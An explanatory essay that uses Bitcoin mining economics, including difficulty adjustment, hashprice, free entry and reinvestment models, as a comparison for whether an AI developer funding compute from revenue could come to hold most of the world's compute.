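# Bitcoin mining's hardware race as a comparison for AI compute races funded by revenue

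## How Bitcoin mining pays, and the question it is used to answer

Bitcoin is a digital currency that has run since January 2009 without a central bank. Computers around the world keep copies of its ledger, the block chain, and a new batch of transactions, called a block, is added about every ten minutes. Miners are the people and companies whose machines compete to add each block, and the winner collects newly issued coins. Miners have spent much of that income on ever faster machines, but their margins still shrank and most of the early leaders disappeared.

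A few AI developers now spend their revenue, along with a lot of outside money, on computing power. Bitcoin mining's history might help show whether one of them could keep doing so until it held most of the world's supply. Judging the comparison requires understanding how mining pays, so the rules of mining come first.

### Guessing for coins

A hash function turns any piece of data into a number that looks random. Changing one character of the input produces an unrelated number. Bitcoin applies a hash function called SHA-256 twice to an 80-byte summary of the block, and the miner must find a version of that summary whose hash falls below a threshold. The summary contains a field, the nonce, that the miner can fill with anything. Miners try one nonce after another because nobody knows a better method.

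*Block Chain*, a guide for Bitcoin developers, explains that if the threshold sits halfway up the range of possible hashes, half of all guesses succeed on average. The real threshold is far lower, so at the end of November 2026 a block took about 620 sextillion guesses (6.2 × 10²³). Checking a winning guess takes one computation. This system, in which a block is hard to produce but easy to verify, is called proof of work. It protects the ledger because anyone who wants to alter an old block must redo the work for that block and every block since.

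Hashrate is the number of guesses per second that a machine, a miner or the whole network makes. Miners measure it in terahashes (TH/s, a trillion guesses per second), petahashes (PH/s, 1,000 TH/s) and exahashes (EH/s, 1,000 PH/s).

The winner's reward consists of a subsidy of new coins and the fees that senders attach to their transactions. The subsidy started at 50 coins per block and halves every 210,000 blocks, roughly every four years. It is now 3.125 coins, will halve again around April 2028 and will reach zero around 2140, according to *Hashprice*, a reference page by the mining-services company Luxor. Fees are tiny at present. BTC Mining Markets' *Bitcoin Difficulty +7.61% at Block 977,760* (2026) put them at 0.61% of the subsidy for the second half of November.

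In *Bitcoin*, the 2008 white paper that set out the currency's design, the pseudonymous inventor Nakamoto compared mining to the way gold miners spend resources to bring gold into circulation. The comparison fails in one respect, because having more miners increases the supply of gold but not the number of bitcoins. Most of the economics of Bitcoin mining follows from this difference.

### The difficulty adjustment

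What holds the number steady is a rule that resets the hardness of the puzzle every 2,016 blocks, the number that would arrive in two weeks at exactly ten minutes each:

new difficulty = old difficulty × (two weeks ÷ time the last 2,016 blocks took)

A single reset can at most quadruple the difficulty or cut it to a quarter. (A small bug in the main Bitcoin software means that it times 2,015 intervals instead of 2,016, which skews the result very slightly.)

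On 27 November 2026, for example, the software raised the difficulty by 7.61%, from 134.82 trillion to 145.09 trillion, because the previous 2,016 blocks had taken 13.0 days instead of 14. Miners had added machines or switched old ones back on. BTC Mining Markets calculated that each petahash then earned about 7.1% fewer coins a day. Two weeks earlier, the difficulty had fallen by 9.13% because the previous 2,016 blocks had taken 15.4 days.

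Over longer periods, the difficulty adjustment keeps up well with changes in hashrate. Cook (2026), in *Bitcoin mining difficulty*, plotted hashrate against difficulty and found the ratio basically constant apart from noise. The visible exception is a dip in mid-2021, when China cracked down on mining and machines shut down faster than the difficulty could adjust.

So the network pays out about 450 coins a day (144 blocks at 3.125 coins each), whether miners run a thousand machines or ten million. In this sense, mining is a contest for a fixed prize, meaning a total reward that does not grow when the contestants spend more. The prize is fixed only in coins. Its dollar value rises and falls with the market, sometimes sharply, but no miner can raise it by buying hardware.

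### What doubling buys

Since every guess has the same chance of winning, a miner's expected income follows from its share:

expected income = share of network hashrate × total reward

Take a miner with 1% of the network, say 10 EH/s out of 1,000.

| | Miner's hashrate | Network's hashrate | Share | Coins per day |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 10 EH/s | 1,000 EH/s | 1% | 4.50 |
| The miner doubles alone | 20 EH/s | 1,010 EH/s | 1.98% | 8.91 |
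| Everyone doubles | 20 EH/s | 2,000 EH/s | 1% | 4.50 |

If one miner doubles its machines and the others don't, its income almost doubles, falling slightly short because the new machines also make the network bigger. If every miner doubles its machines, each uses twice as much electricity and earns the same income as before.

The difficulty doesn't change until the next reset, so if every miner doubled their computing power on the first day of a period, blocks would arrive every five minutes and each miner would earn twice as much per day. The period's 2,016 blocks would be finished in a week, the difficulty would double, and the extra income would end.

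If the other miners double their capacity and this one does not, its share drops to about half a percent. Each miner therefore has a reason to buy, even when all of them would be better off if nobody did. Once they have all bought, who profits depends on how easily newcomers can join.

### Hashprice

Miners summarise their earnings in one number, hashprice, a term that Luxor coined in 2019. It is the revenue that one unit of hashrate brings in per day, before electricity or any other cost:

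hashprice = (subsidy + fees) × blocks per day × coin price ÷ network hashrate

The network's hashrate is the only input that nobody can observe directly, but it can be estimated from the difficulty. A difficulty of 1 means about 4.3 billion guesses per block, or roughly 7.16 million guesses per second over ten minutes. On 30 November 2026 the difficulty was 145.09 trillion. Multiplying that by 7.16 million gives a hashrate of about 1,039 EH/s, or 1.039 million PH/s. The day's 450 new coins, at about $58,600 each, were worth $26.4 million. Dividing that by 1.039 million gives a hashprice of roughly $25 per PH/s per day. CoinLab's *Bitcoin hashprice explained* (2026) gives $25.7 for the same day because it counts fees and uses a slightly higher coin price.

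CoinLab noted that this was below the previous record low of just under $32, set in February 2026, and about half the level of June 2024. At the start of November, EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Revenue Per EH/s Falls 14.2% to $33,095 a Day* (2026) had reported the equivalent of $33 per PH/s. The difficulty was slightly higher then than at the end of the month, so competition among miners cannot explain the drop, which came from a fall in the coin's price. A falling hashprice is therefore a sign of a tightening race only if it remains after accounting for changes in the coin's price.

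Expected income is also only an average, and what a miner actually earns depends on chance. A miner running one petahash alone at the end of November would have found a block about once in twenty years. Most miners therefore join pools, which combine their members' guesses and share the rewards in proportion to the work each member does.

### From CPUs to ASICs

The first miners used their computers' ordinary processors (CPUs). A very good CPU made 33 million guesses per second, according to Taylor's (2017) history of the hardware. The first public software for mining on graphics cards (GPUs) appeared in September 2010, and a $450 card eventually reached 675 million guesses per second. FPGAs, chips whose circuits the owner can reconfigure, followed in June 2011. They cost more per guess than graphics cards but used up to five times less energy, and they might have taken over had ASICs not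 arrived so soon. An ASIC is a chip built for one task, in this case computing Bitcoin's hash function. The first one appeared in January 2013, and competition among the companies selling them soon made mining on any other hardware unprofitable. By 2017, Bitmain's Antminer S9, a shoebox-sized ASIC machine, made 13.5 trillion guesses per second for $2,100, about 400,000 times the rate of the CPU.

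Each step made the previous machines obsolete, and so did growth in the network alone. Taylor calculated that, at the average pace of difficulty growth up to 2017, a machine earned more than half of its lifetime coins in its first three months. At the hashprice of late November 2026, the S9 would cover its power bill only where electricity cost about 1.1 cents per kilowatt-hour or less.

In July 2017 the network ran at about 6 EH/s and paid miners 1,800 coins a day, worth around $2,500 each, or about $750 per PH/s per day. By November 2026 the hashrate had grown about 170-fold and the dollar value of the daily payout about sixfold, so revenue per unit of hashrate had fallen by about 97%. Much of that fall reflects cheaper and more efficient machines, so profit can't be inferred from it alone. But a miner that kept its 2017 hashrate unchanged would have lost almost all of its mining income.

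### The question about AI

AI developers describe their business in terms that a Bitcoin miner in 2013 would recognise. In *A business that scales with the value of intelligence*, Friar (2026), OpenAI's finance chief, wrote that "revenue funds the next wave of compute". Compute means the chips that train and run AI models, and the processing those chips deliver. She wrote that better models then bring in more customers and revenue, and that the cycle compounds. By her figures, OpenAI's computing capacity grew from 0.2 to about 1.9 gigawatts between 2023 and 2025, while its annualised revenue grew from $2 billion to more than $20 billion. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Building abundant intelligence* (2026) again linked adoption to revenue.

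Some observers expect the loop to concentrate compute in a few labs. A chapter of an interview on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast is titled "Two labs will soon control most of the world's compute".

Growth of this kind need not make compute more concentrated, just as doubling a miner's hashrate need not raise its income if other miners double theirs too. *Pulling away* here means a sustained rise in one contestant's share of all effective compute, which requires it to grow faster than the rest. Effective compute is compute multiplied by the efficiency of the software that runs on it, so a developer whose methods get twice as much out of each chip counts as having twice the chips.

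Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* illustrates the difference. OpenAI tripled its power capacity in 2025, but its computing power grew about fourfold once Epoch AI accounted for newer chips doing more per watt. The world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled over the same period, so OpenAI's share rose, though most of that compute was still outside the top labs.

A gap in growth rates of that size would matter a great deal if it lasted. Suppose a developer holds 10% of the world's compute and grows fourfold a year while everyone else together grows threefold. After five years it holds 32%, and after ten years 66%. The dispute is over whether the forces that closed such gaps in mining would also close this one.

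A Bitcoin miner with most of the hashrate can reliably rewrite recent transactions, and this power depends on the miner's share of the hashrate, however many machines that takes. The stakes of one party holding a very large share are higher in AI. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) starts from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a lead big enough to make world domination possible. It examines whether a country could gain such a lead through economic growth alone, without attacking anyone or breaking any international norm. A country could not do so if all economies grew at the same exponential rate, because their relative sizes would never change. It might if bigger economies grew faster, and the main obstacle would then be rivals copying the leader's technology. The essay, which describes itself as speculative, rates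 the same outcome as less likely for a single company than for a country, "but strikingly plausible".

A developer far ahead of the others would have few rivals to check it, and none of similar size to offset flaws in its models or leadership. But it could also more easily hold back a model it had concerns about, whereas each month of delay would put a developer with close competitors at a disadvantage. An even race is therefore not obviously safer, but planning for either outcome depends on knowing which one to expect.

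Bitcoin mining does not provide a way to estimate the probability of that. An investor's note from Eaton Vance describes the usual way to estimate a probability from past cases and applies it to OpenAI's own revenue forecast. The method is to find the share of comparable companies that reached a given growth rate, use it as a starting estimate, and update it as results come in. This requires many comparable cases, and Bitcoin mining is closer to a single case than to a sample because its many miners all competed in one contest under the same rules.

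A single case can refute a general claim. If miners reinvested heavily and still failed to pull away from their competitors, then reinvesting revenue in compute is not enough by itself to produce a runaway leader. The case can also show why they failed, and we can check whether the same conditions hold elsewhere. In mining, the prize is fixed, newcomers can buy the same machines as everyone else, and a miner's hashrate does not help it design a better chip. AI may differ on all three. Where it does, the mining argument no longer shows that a leader's share must stall, but the difference alone doesn't show that the share will keep rising. For example, even if a developer's prize grows with its spending, competitors who copy its methods within months could keep its share from growing.

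## Free entry and the shrinking mining margin

Mining profits depend on who can start mining, because that determines how much miners spend to win the available coins. The difficulty adjustment fixes only the number of coins they share, though it often gets the blame for thin margins because every rise in difficulty cuts what a machine earns.

If a law let only ten companies mine, with one small machine each, the difficulty would fall until the ten machines together found a block every ten minutes. The companies would share the usual 450 coins a day and spend almost nothing to get them. Mining would be extremely profitable, even though the difficulty adjustment would work exactly as it does now.

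In reality, mining has free entry. Anyone can order a machine and download the software, so outsiders who saw such profits would join. Each newcomer takes coins from existing miners, and newcomers keep arriving until joining no longer pays.

Mining margins shrink because anyone can compete for a fixed prize. Without the difficulty adjustment, the puzzle would not get harder as miners joined, and a newcomer's machines would produce extra coins without taking any from existing miners. Those miners would lose only if the extra coins pushed the price down.

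### How much miners spend on a fixed prize

Suppose that *n* equally efficient miners compete for a daily prize *P*. A miner that spends *s* while all the others together spend *S* can expect

profit = P × s ÷ (s + S) − s

It will keep spending more until an extra dollar brings in only one extra dollar of expected prize. When every miner does this, they spend between them

total spending = P × (n − 1) ÷ n

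Spending here means electricity plus the daily cost of owning the machines. For the prize at the end of November 2026, about $26.4 million a day:

| Number of miners | Share of prize spent | Combined profit per day | Profit per miner per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | $13.2 million | $6.6 million |
| 10 | 90% | $2.64 million | $264,000 |
| 100 | 99% | $264,000 | $2,640 |

This calculation does not involve the difficulty. Ma, Gans and Tourky (2018), in *Market Structure in Bitcoin Mining*, reached the same conclusion from a model that includes Bitcoin's rules. They modeled mining as the kind of race economists use to describe research and development, where several firms spend money and only the first to succeed gets paid. In their model, each of N identical miners chooses how much computing power to run.

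If the number of miners is fixed, they can go on making a profit, provided there are few of them or the prize is large. With free entry, new miners join whenever the prize exceeds the total cost of competing for it. Blocks then arrive too fast, the difficulty rises, and the process continues until

N × cost per miner = P

At that point, miners spend the whole reward on machines and power. For a given reward, free entry alone determines how much they spend, and the mining difficulty determines only how long a block takes.

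Ma and colleagues also considered a network that aimed for a block every five minutes instead of every ten. The puzzle would be easier, but miners would spend twice as much per hour because they would compete for the same reward twice as often. A monopolist, by contrast, could run the whole network on a laptop. It would win every block however little computing it did, so it would do as little as possible and keep the entire reward.

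The proof assumes that all miners have the same costs and that none is big enough to influence the difficulty alone. Real miners pay different prices for power, and those with the cheapest power can stay profitable even when the last miner to enter makes no profit. Profit here means what is left after paying for electricity, the machines and a normal return on the money invested in them. A miner with zero profit can therefore still earn well above its electricity bill, so a positive operating margin doesn't show that entry has failed to drive profit to zero.

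### The falling ceiling

A miner buys a machine once and then has to earn back its price over months or years. *Capital Costs Protect the Network* (Kılıç and Akar, 2026) separates operating costs such as electricity, which miners pay only while they mine, from capital costs, which they pay even when the machines are idle. Newcomers join only if they expect revenue to cover both, but a miner who already owns a machine will keep running it as long as revenue covers the electricity.

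*An Equilibrium Model of the Market for Bitcoin Mining* (Prat and Walter, 2018) bases its model on this difference. The model's main variable is the network's dollar reward divided by its hashrate, which is essentially hashprice.

1. An ASIC has no use outside mining. If mining becomes unprofitable, it does so for every potential buyer at once, so the owner can't get the money back by selling the machine. Prat and Walter simplify further and assume that nobody ever switches a machine off.
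2. The dollar reward moves unpredictably, mostly because the coin's price does. A buyer has to weigh the machine's price against the revenue it can expect over its whole life, less electricity.
3. Free entry means that this sum can never stay positive. As soon as hashprice is high enough for a new machine to pay, miners buy machines, the hashrate grows and hashprice comes back down. Hashprice therefore has a ceiling.
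4. Machines keep getting cheaper and more efficient per unit of hashrate. A newcomer next year will be content with less revenue than a newcomer today, so the ceiling falls at the rate of technical progress.

The general formula for the ceiling is messy, but it becomes simple if the expected growth rate of the reward happens to equal the interest rate:

ceiling = (machine price + value today of all its future power bills) × (interest rate + rate of technical progress + half the variance of the reward's growth)

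Faster technical progress lowers costs over time, but it also raises today's ceiling on income relative to today's costs. Buyers know that better machines will soon cut their income, so they need to earn more at the start. Volatility also raises the ceiling, because owners bear the full loss when the coin's price falls, while new machines limit their gains when it rises.

Suppose the ceiling is $100 per PH/s per day and hashprice is $80. The coin's price jumps by 50%, which would take hashprice to $120. Miners buy enough machines to raise the hashrate by 20%, and hashprice settles at $100. Then the coin loses a third of its value and hashprice drops to $67. Miners stop buying machines but keep running the ones they have, because those are already paid for. If the ceiling falls by 53% a year, the rate Prat and Walter estimated for 2014–17, it reaches $67 after a little over six months and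 miners start buying again. After a full year hashprice is down to $47, even though the coin's price has not moved since its fall.

Bertucci, Bertucci and colleagues (2020), in *Mean Field Game Approach to Bitcoin Mining*, reached a similar conclusion with different mathematics. If the coin price is constant, miners eventually buy new machines only to offset the obsolescence of old ones. Hashrate then grows at the rate of technical progress, but miners are no better off. Each machine retains some value if expansion is slow, for example because warehouses take time to build or chips are scarce, but that value disappears as these frictions do.

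### Testing the model

Prat and Walter checked their model against daily rewards, which the ledger and the exchanges record, and hashrates estimated from the number of blocks found each day. They studied April 2011 to January 2013, when most miners used graphics cards, and October 2014 to March 2017, when they used ASICs. They left out the months in between because the switch to ASICs broke the assumption of steady progress. After they corrected for ordinary improvement in chips, revenue per unit of hashrate fluctuated around one level before the switch and a much lower one after it.

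For each period, they chose the ceiling's height and rate of decline to match the simulated hashrate to the real one as closely as possible. Each day the simulated hashrate stays the same unless hashprice would exceed the ceiling, in which case it rises just enough to prevent that.

The price of a unit of hashrate fell by a factor of about 3.3 a year in the first period and 2.1 in the second. Moore's law, the rule of thumb that chips double in performance every two years, would give about 1.4. In the second period, a machine earning revenue at the ceiling made roughly 106% a year of its price and future power bills combined. If its revenue had stayed at that rate, it would have covered both in eleven months. In the model, the machine only breaks even on average because the ceiling falls by more than half every year.

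With two adjustable parameters against 608 and 913 data points, the simulated hashrate followed the real one closely over the long run. Both curves mostly rise, which makes the close fit less impressive, so the forecasting test matters more. Prat and Walter fitted the model to only the first part of the ASIC period and used it to predict the rest. The predictions stayed accurate even when the fitting period was short. They could do only a limited test on the graphics-card years, when the hashrate rose only at the beginning and the end. The model takes the coin's actual price as given and predicts only how miners respond to it.

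The model did worse around the July 2016 halving, which real miners anticipated but its simulated miners did not. It also failed when the coin's price rose 30% or more in a day, because factories can't deliver machines that fast. In those cases hashprice went above the ceiling for a while, then came down because the hashrate caught up, not because the coin's price fell back. This is fairly direct evidence that entry, with a delay, was taking the profit away. Miners did make money in the weeks between a price jump and the arrival of other miners' new machines.

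In the published version of their paper, Prat and Walter (2021) added that miners had invested a significant share of their rewards in equipment and that miners' profit from creating new money (seigniorage) was limited.

The model doesn't allow the hashrate to fall, but it fell a lot in late 2018 and 2021. *Bitcoin Mining and Electricity Consumption* (Dai, Kou and colleagues, 2021) therefore lets miners retire machines permanently. Miners buy machines when expected revenue covers the machine and its power, retire them when it no longer covers the power alone, and do neither in between.

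The distance between floor and ceiling explains why poor returns can last a long time without driving many miners out. Garratt and van Oordt (2020), in *Why Fixed Costs Matter for Proof-of-Work Based Cryptocurrencies*, showed that currencies mined on specialised hardware (ASICs) lose less computing power than other currencies when their price drops. Owners of graphics cards can sell them to gamers, but ASIC owners can only keep mining or switch off.

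Prat and Walter called mining a perfect laboratory for models of this kind. Entry needs no licence or special skill, two machines earn exactly twice as much as one, and the protocol fixes in advance how much an extra machine will reduce everyone else's earnings. Few industries meet even most of these conditions, so the close fit is a reason to trust the theory where they hold but little evidence of how well it works elsewhere.

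### How long a machine keeps earning

Because the ceiling falls, machines earn most of their income early. Taylor calculated that, in the years up to 2017, a machine mined over half of its lifetime coins in its first three months. If its output declined steadily at that pace, less than a sixteenth of the total would remain to be mined after one year.

Estimates of how long later machines stay useful differ by a factor of three. *Depreciation* (DSHR's Blog, 2025) compares two of them. Paul Butler used hashrate history to estimate how quickly the output of machines bought in each quarter fell from its starting level. He found that early graphics cards lasted about five quarters and recent ASICs about sixteen. Alex de Vries and Christian Stoll compared the value of the coins a machine produces with the cost of its power, and got about five quarters for ASICs. *Depreciation* favors the shorter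 estimate, on the grounds that a machine is obsolete when it stops paying for its electricity, even if it still produces a few coins.

That is the right test, but its result depends on the owner's power price, and five quarters is too short for recent machines. The investment firm VanEck tracked the highest power price at which an Antminer S19 XP, a machine from 2022, could still cover its electricity costs. That price fell from about 12 cents per kilowatt-hour in December 2024 to 7.7 cents a year later, so an owner paying ten cents would have had to switch off at some point in 2025, after roughly three years. At five cents, the same machine, which uses 21.5 joules per trillion guesses, breaks even at a hashprice of about $26. The market first reached that level at the end of November 2026, which gives the machine a working life of about four years, close to Butler's sixteen quarters.

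Lifetimes probably lengthened because progress slowed. Prat and Walter's estimates already show this between their two periods, and they put it down to chip-specific tricks becoming harder to find. But four years of covering the power bill is not four years of good income, and the last of them contribute very little towards the purchase price. Mining companies' accounts have spread that price evenly over five years, according to DSHR's Blog, which makes profits look higher early on than they are. (Investors are now having the same argument about AI chips.)

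### Mining in late 2026

On 22 November 2025 hashprice fell to $35.06 per PH/s per day, a record low at the time. Harper and Farahani, in *Hashprice At All Time Lows*, blamed the falling coin price, very low fees and a difficulty that had doubled since the previous bottom. In November alone, average hashprice fell 17.9%, while the coin's price fell 15.5% and difficulty rose 2.7%, according to Hashrate Index's *Luxor Hashrate Lookback Series*. Hashprice mostly follows the coin's price from month to month, and entry takes years to matter as much.

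By then new machines no longer looked worth buying. TheEnergyMag's *Miner Weekly* (2025) put the median total cost of publicly traded miners at about $44 per PH/s per day, well above what they were earning. The newest machines needed more than 1,000 days to pay for themselves, but the next halving was about 850 days away. In the model's terms, hashprice was far below the ceiling.

Bitcoin's mining difficulty peaked at 155.97 trillion on 29 October 2025. It fell about 20%, to 124.93 trillion, in mid-June 2026 and recovered to 148.36 trillion by late October, according to EconoTimes' *Bitcoin Mining Difficulty Sets a Record 374-Day Gap Below Its Peak* (2026). By 7 November it had been below its peak for 374 days, longer than after the crash of 2011 (364 days) or China's ban on mining in 2021 (253 days), and it has still not returned to that peak. Ishtiaque's *Bitcoin Price Today* (2026) reported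 in late November that the analytics firm Glassnode had flagged a year-on-year fall in the hashrate.

Things then got worse quickly. On 6 December hashprice stood at $19.04, about 27% below the record low of $25.93 set a week earlier, as Belov (2026), in *Bitcoin Miners Face Record Pressure With Hashprice Below $20*, reported. The difficulty did not change between those dates, so the coin's price must account for nearly all of the drop. Belov compared two machines by the manufacturer Bitmain at a power price of five cents per kilowatt-hour:

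| | Antminer S21 XP | Antminer S19K Pro (older) |
|---|---|---|
| Hashrate | 270 TH/s | 120 TH/s |
| Power use | 3,645 W | 2,760 W |
| Revenue per day | $5.14 | $2.28 |
| Electricity per day | $4.37 | $3.31 |
| Left over per day | $0.77 | −$1.03 |
| Highest power price it can cover | 5.9 cents | 3.5 cents |

These figures leave out pool charges, repairs, extra cooling and the price of the machine. The owner of the better machine has 77 cents a day, or about $280 a year, to cover these expenses, while the owner of the older one would save a dollar a day by switching it off.

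### What happens when miners leave

Since the prize is fixed, when a miner leaves, the remaining miners earn the coins it would have earned. If a tenth of the network's hashrate had switched off in early December and the coin's price had held, hashprice would have risen by 11% after the next adjustment, to about $21.20. The S21 XP's electricity bill would have stayed the same, so its margin would have risen by nearly three quarters, from 77 cents to about $1.34. If hashrate had instead grown by 10%, the margin would have fallen to 30 cents. Small changes in competition therefore have a large effect on the profits of miners who barely cover their power.

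The 6.59% cut in difficulty that Belov expected next would raise hashprice only to about $20.40. The S19K Pro needs about $27.60 to pay for power at five cents. If the coin price stayed the same, difficulty would have to fall by 31% in total for hashprice to reach that level, which is more than it fell between October 2025 and June 2026.

Such relief also tends to be temporary. Owners can switch idle machines back on, without buying anything, once hashprice rises above the machines' break-even point. Difficulty rose by 19% between June and late October 2026. The rise could reflect returning machines, new deliveries or both, but in any case the miners who had stayed did not keep the extra coins for long.

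Miners left slowly in 2026 compared with the fall in the coin's price, as Garratt and van Oordt's result would suggest. From October 2025 to the end of July 2026, the price fell by nearly half and the mining difficulty by a fifth. ChinaTechNews' *Bitcoin mining capitulation* (2026) cites an estimate by the asset manager CoinShares that 15–20% of the world's mining machines were running at a loss in March. Some companies covered their losses by selling coins they had saved. Publicly traded miners sold more than 32,000 coins in the first quarter, more than in all of 2025. One of them, Riot Platforms, sold 3,778 coins that quarter and mined only 1,473.

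Many of these companies also found that they could use their sites for AI. Mining sites already have grid connections, power contracts, buildings and cooling, all of which AI data centres need, though often in a different form. Hut 8, Core Scientific and TeraWulf have signed multi-billion-dollar agreements to provide data-centre capacity for AI, and ChinaTechNews puts the total for Hut 8's contracts at $26.6 billion. EconoTimes reported that Core Scientific plans to end its own mining by 31 December 2026 and that Keel Infrastructure stopped mining at its US sites in the second quarter.

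The mining chips in these buildings are worth almost nothing to an AI company, but the power contract keeps its value because buyers outside mining want it. Investors seem to have noticed, since a group of mining stocks gained 56% in early 2026 while bitcoin fell 17%. A miner that had spent everything on machines and rented space in someone else's building would have had little to offer an AI tenant, however large its share of the hashrate.

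The move into AI probably also explains some of the hashrate that left in 2026. In the models, a miner stops when revenue no longer covers electricity, but a company that can lease its power to an AI developer has reason to stop as soon as the lease would pay more than mining, even if its machines still make money. Hashrate that leaves for this reason is less likely to come back when hashprice recovers, because the power is leased under a long contract. The remaining miners would therefore gain for longer than they do when rivals merely switch off.

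Not every mining site can become a data centre. In November, Keel was still mining in Québec, where it needs the regulator's approval to convert its site.

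## When reinvested revenue raises a miner's share

Free entry keeps profits low for the average miner, but a single miner could still raise its share by spending more of its income on machines. Whether that works depends on how much everyone else spends, including people who have not started mining yet.

### The arithmetic of reinvestment

The equation in this section is an illustration worked out for the comparison with AI, not a published result. Suppose all miners pay the same price for machines, and all machines lose value at the same rate *d* as they wear out and better ones are released. Replacing every machine in the network would cost *V*, and together the machines earn *R* a year. A miner with a share *s* of the hashrate owns machines worth *sV* and earns *sR* a year.

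1. The miner spends a fraction *k* of its revenue on new machines. This is its reinvestment rate. It adds *ksR* a year to machines worth *sV*, so their value grows at k × (R ÷ V) − d.
2. All existing miners together spend *KR*, where *K* is the average reinvestment rate, weighted by each miner's share. Newcomers bring outside capital, meaning money from investors or lenders, and spend *xR* of it on machines. The value of the whole network's machines therefore grows at (K + x) × (R ÷ V) − d.
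3. The miner's share grows at the difference between these two rates:

growth of share = (R ÷ V) × (k − K − x)

The loss of value doesn't affect a miner's share because every miner's machines lose value at the same rate. For example, a network's yearly revenue might be 80% of the value of its machines (R ÷ V = 0.8), with machines losing 40% of their value a year and the average miner reinvesting half its revenue (K = 0.5).

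| | Growth of the miner's machines | Growth of the network's machines | Growth of the miner's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Miner reinvests 60%, no newcomers | 8% | 0% | +8% |
| Miner reinvests 60%, newcomers add 20% of R | 8% | 16% | −8% |
| Miner reinvests 50%, no newcomers | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Miner reinvests 50%, newcomers add 20% of R | 0% | 16% | −16% |

In the first two rows, the miner behaves the same way and its fleet grows equally fast. Its 1% share would grow to about 1.5% in five years if no newcomers entered, but would shrink to about 0.7% if they did. With newcomers, the miner would have to reinvest 70% of its revenue to keep its share at 1%.

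The round figure of 0.8 is probably close. CleanSpark, a listed American miner, reported revenue of $136.4 million for the first quarter of 2026 and mining assets worth $807.9 million. At that rate, its annual revenue is about 0.68 times its mining assets, though the book value of machines can differ a lot from their replacement cost.

The miner's share, *s*, does not appear in the equation. A miner with 20% of the network buys a hundred times as many machines as one with 0.2% if both reinvest the same fraction of their revenue, but it also needs a hundred times as many to keep its share. No miner's share would change if all of them raised the fraction they reinvest from 50% to 90%.

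A miner that reinvests more than its rivals gains more slowly as it gets bigger, because it makes up a growing part of the average it has to beat. Suppose its rivals reinvest 50% of their revenue and it reinvests 60%. At a 1% share, it gains on the network by nearly 8% a year, but at a 50% share, the network's average reinvestment rate has risen to 55% and the gain has halved to 4%. Without any newcomers, the miner would take about 57 years to go from 1% of the network to half of it, and Bitcoin is less than 18 years old.

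A large gap in reinvestment rates would shorten that considerably, but a miner funded only by revenue has to pay for electricity first. In early December 2026, electricity cost 85% of revenue even for the better of Belov's two machines, so its owner could reinvest at most 15%. To reinvest more, a miner needs cheaper power or outside capital.

Outside capital can also go to established miners, whose reinvestment rates include it and can therefore exceed 100%. A competitor that buys machines only from revenue loses share whether investors' money pays for a newcomer's machines or an established rival's.

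### Models in which the rich get richer

The equation takes reinvestment rates as given. Size would matter after all if wealthy miners had a reason to spend a larger fraction of their income than poor ones. *A Mean Field Games Model for Cryptocurrency Mining* (Li, Reppen and Sircar, 2019) finds that they do, because the fear of going broke restrains poor miners more.

A mean field game models a contest with a very large number of players. Each player responds to the average of the others, which is much easier to compute than a response to every rival separately. In the main example of Li and colleagues, about a thousand miners start with different amounts of wealth, mostly between 80 and 100 units, with an average of 90. A win brings in 3 units. At every moment, each miner chooses how much hashrate to run and pays in proportion to it. Each miner aims to be as well off as possible at a fixed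 end date, but is averse to risk because each extra unit of wealth is worth less to it than the one before. Miners cannot borrow, so a miner whose wealth reaches zero is out of the game.

Miners must pay for electricity whether or not they win a reward. Losing a given sum hurts a poor miner more than a rich one, so poor miners run less hashrate, and those with wealth below about 80 run none. Richer miners run more and win more often. Over time, most miners' wealth falls towards the level at which they stop mining, while a smaller group grows richer.

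The proportion of miners with more than 100 units rises from around 2% to 18%, and that group's share of profits at any given moment rises from 4% to 41%. Most of the increase in profit share happens because the group becomes about nine times as large. Its average member earns about twice as much as the average miner at the beginning, and a little over twice as much at the end. The model therefore produces a widening gap between those who mine and those who give up, but no single miner pulls far ahead of the rest.

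When Li and colleagues let miners borrow freely without interest, the effect vanished, and all miners ran the same hashrate whatever their wealth. Li and colleagues attributed this to the borrowing, but they also changed how they modeled risk aversion, so that a miner's attitude to a given gamble no longer depended on its wealth. That assumption alone would remove much of the reason for rich and poor miners to behave differently.

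More competition reduced the concentration. With 10,000 miners instead of 1,000, the wealth a miner needed before it was worth mining rose from about 75 to about 90 (both measured a third of the way through the game). This kept out more of the poor, but profits also fell for those who kept mining, so fewer miners became rich. A higher coin price instead increased the wealthy miners' lead. In practice, a higher price also attracts newcomers, and the model can't show which effect would be larger because the number of miners is an input.

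The model also assumes that miners work alone. Real miners can join pools to smooth their income, which reduces the risk that drives the result. Pooling doesn't protect them from swings in the coin's price, which can also ruin a small miner, but the model keeps that price constant. So the model's mechanism probably mattered more for individuals mining alone than it does for companies today.

Li and colleagues had computed their results without a proof that the game has an equilibrium, a state in which every miner's choice is the best response to the average and the choices together produce that average. García, Sircar and Soner (2025) proved that an equilibrium exists in *Mean Field Games of Control and Cryptocurrency Mining*. They also solved a version in which time moves in steps. They guessed the network's hashrate, computed each miner's best policy, worked out the resulting hashrate,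 moved the guess part of the way towards it and repeated the process. This method converged from every constant starting guess they tried.

Again, miners below a certain wealth dropped out, and a small percentage of the population grew steadily richer. The earlier numerical method is therefore unlikely to have caused the concentration. But García and colleagues kept the same assumptions about pools, borrowing and entry, so their work adds no evidence about real miners.

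Wealthy miners in these models gain because they spend a larger fraction of their wealth, and because no investor backs poor miners or newcomers. A poor miner with a good power contract and a willing lender could keep mining.

### What happens when everyone reinvests everything

Some cryptocurrencies replace proof of work with proof of stake, which doesn't require warehouses of machines. The network picks a coin owner at random to add the next block and rewards that owner with new coins. Each owner's chance of being picked equals their share of all coins. Critics have argued that this must make the rich ever richer, since each win increases the chance of the next one.

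Roşu and Saleh (2020), in *Evolution of Shares in a Proof-of-Stake Cryptocurrency*, showed that this snowball argument is wrong. Suppose ten investors own one coin each, and the reward is one coin. Each investor has a 10% chance of winning, which raises their share from 1/10 to 2/11, a gain of 8.2 percentage points. They have a 90% chance of losing, which lowers their share to 1/11, a loss of 0.9 points, so the average change is exactly zero.

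The same holds when investors have unequal holdings. A rich investor wins more often, but whenever someone else wins, its share falls by more than a poor investor's does. Each investor's expected future share therefore equals its present share, which makes the share what mathematicians call a martingale. Roşu and Saleh found that buying extra coins does not help either, at least for investors who care only about average returns. The buyer wins more rewards, but new coins also dilute a larger holding, and the two effects cancel.

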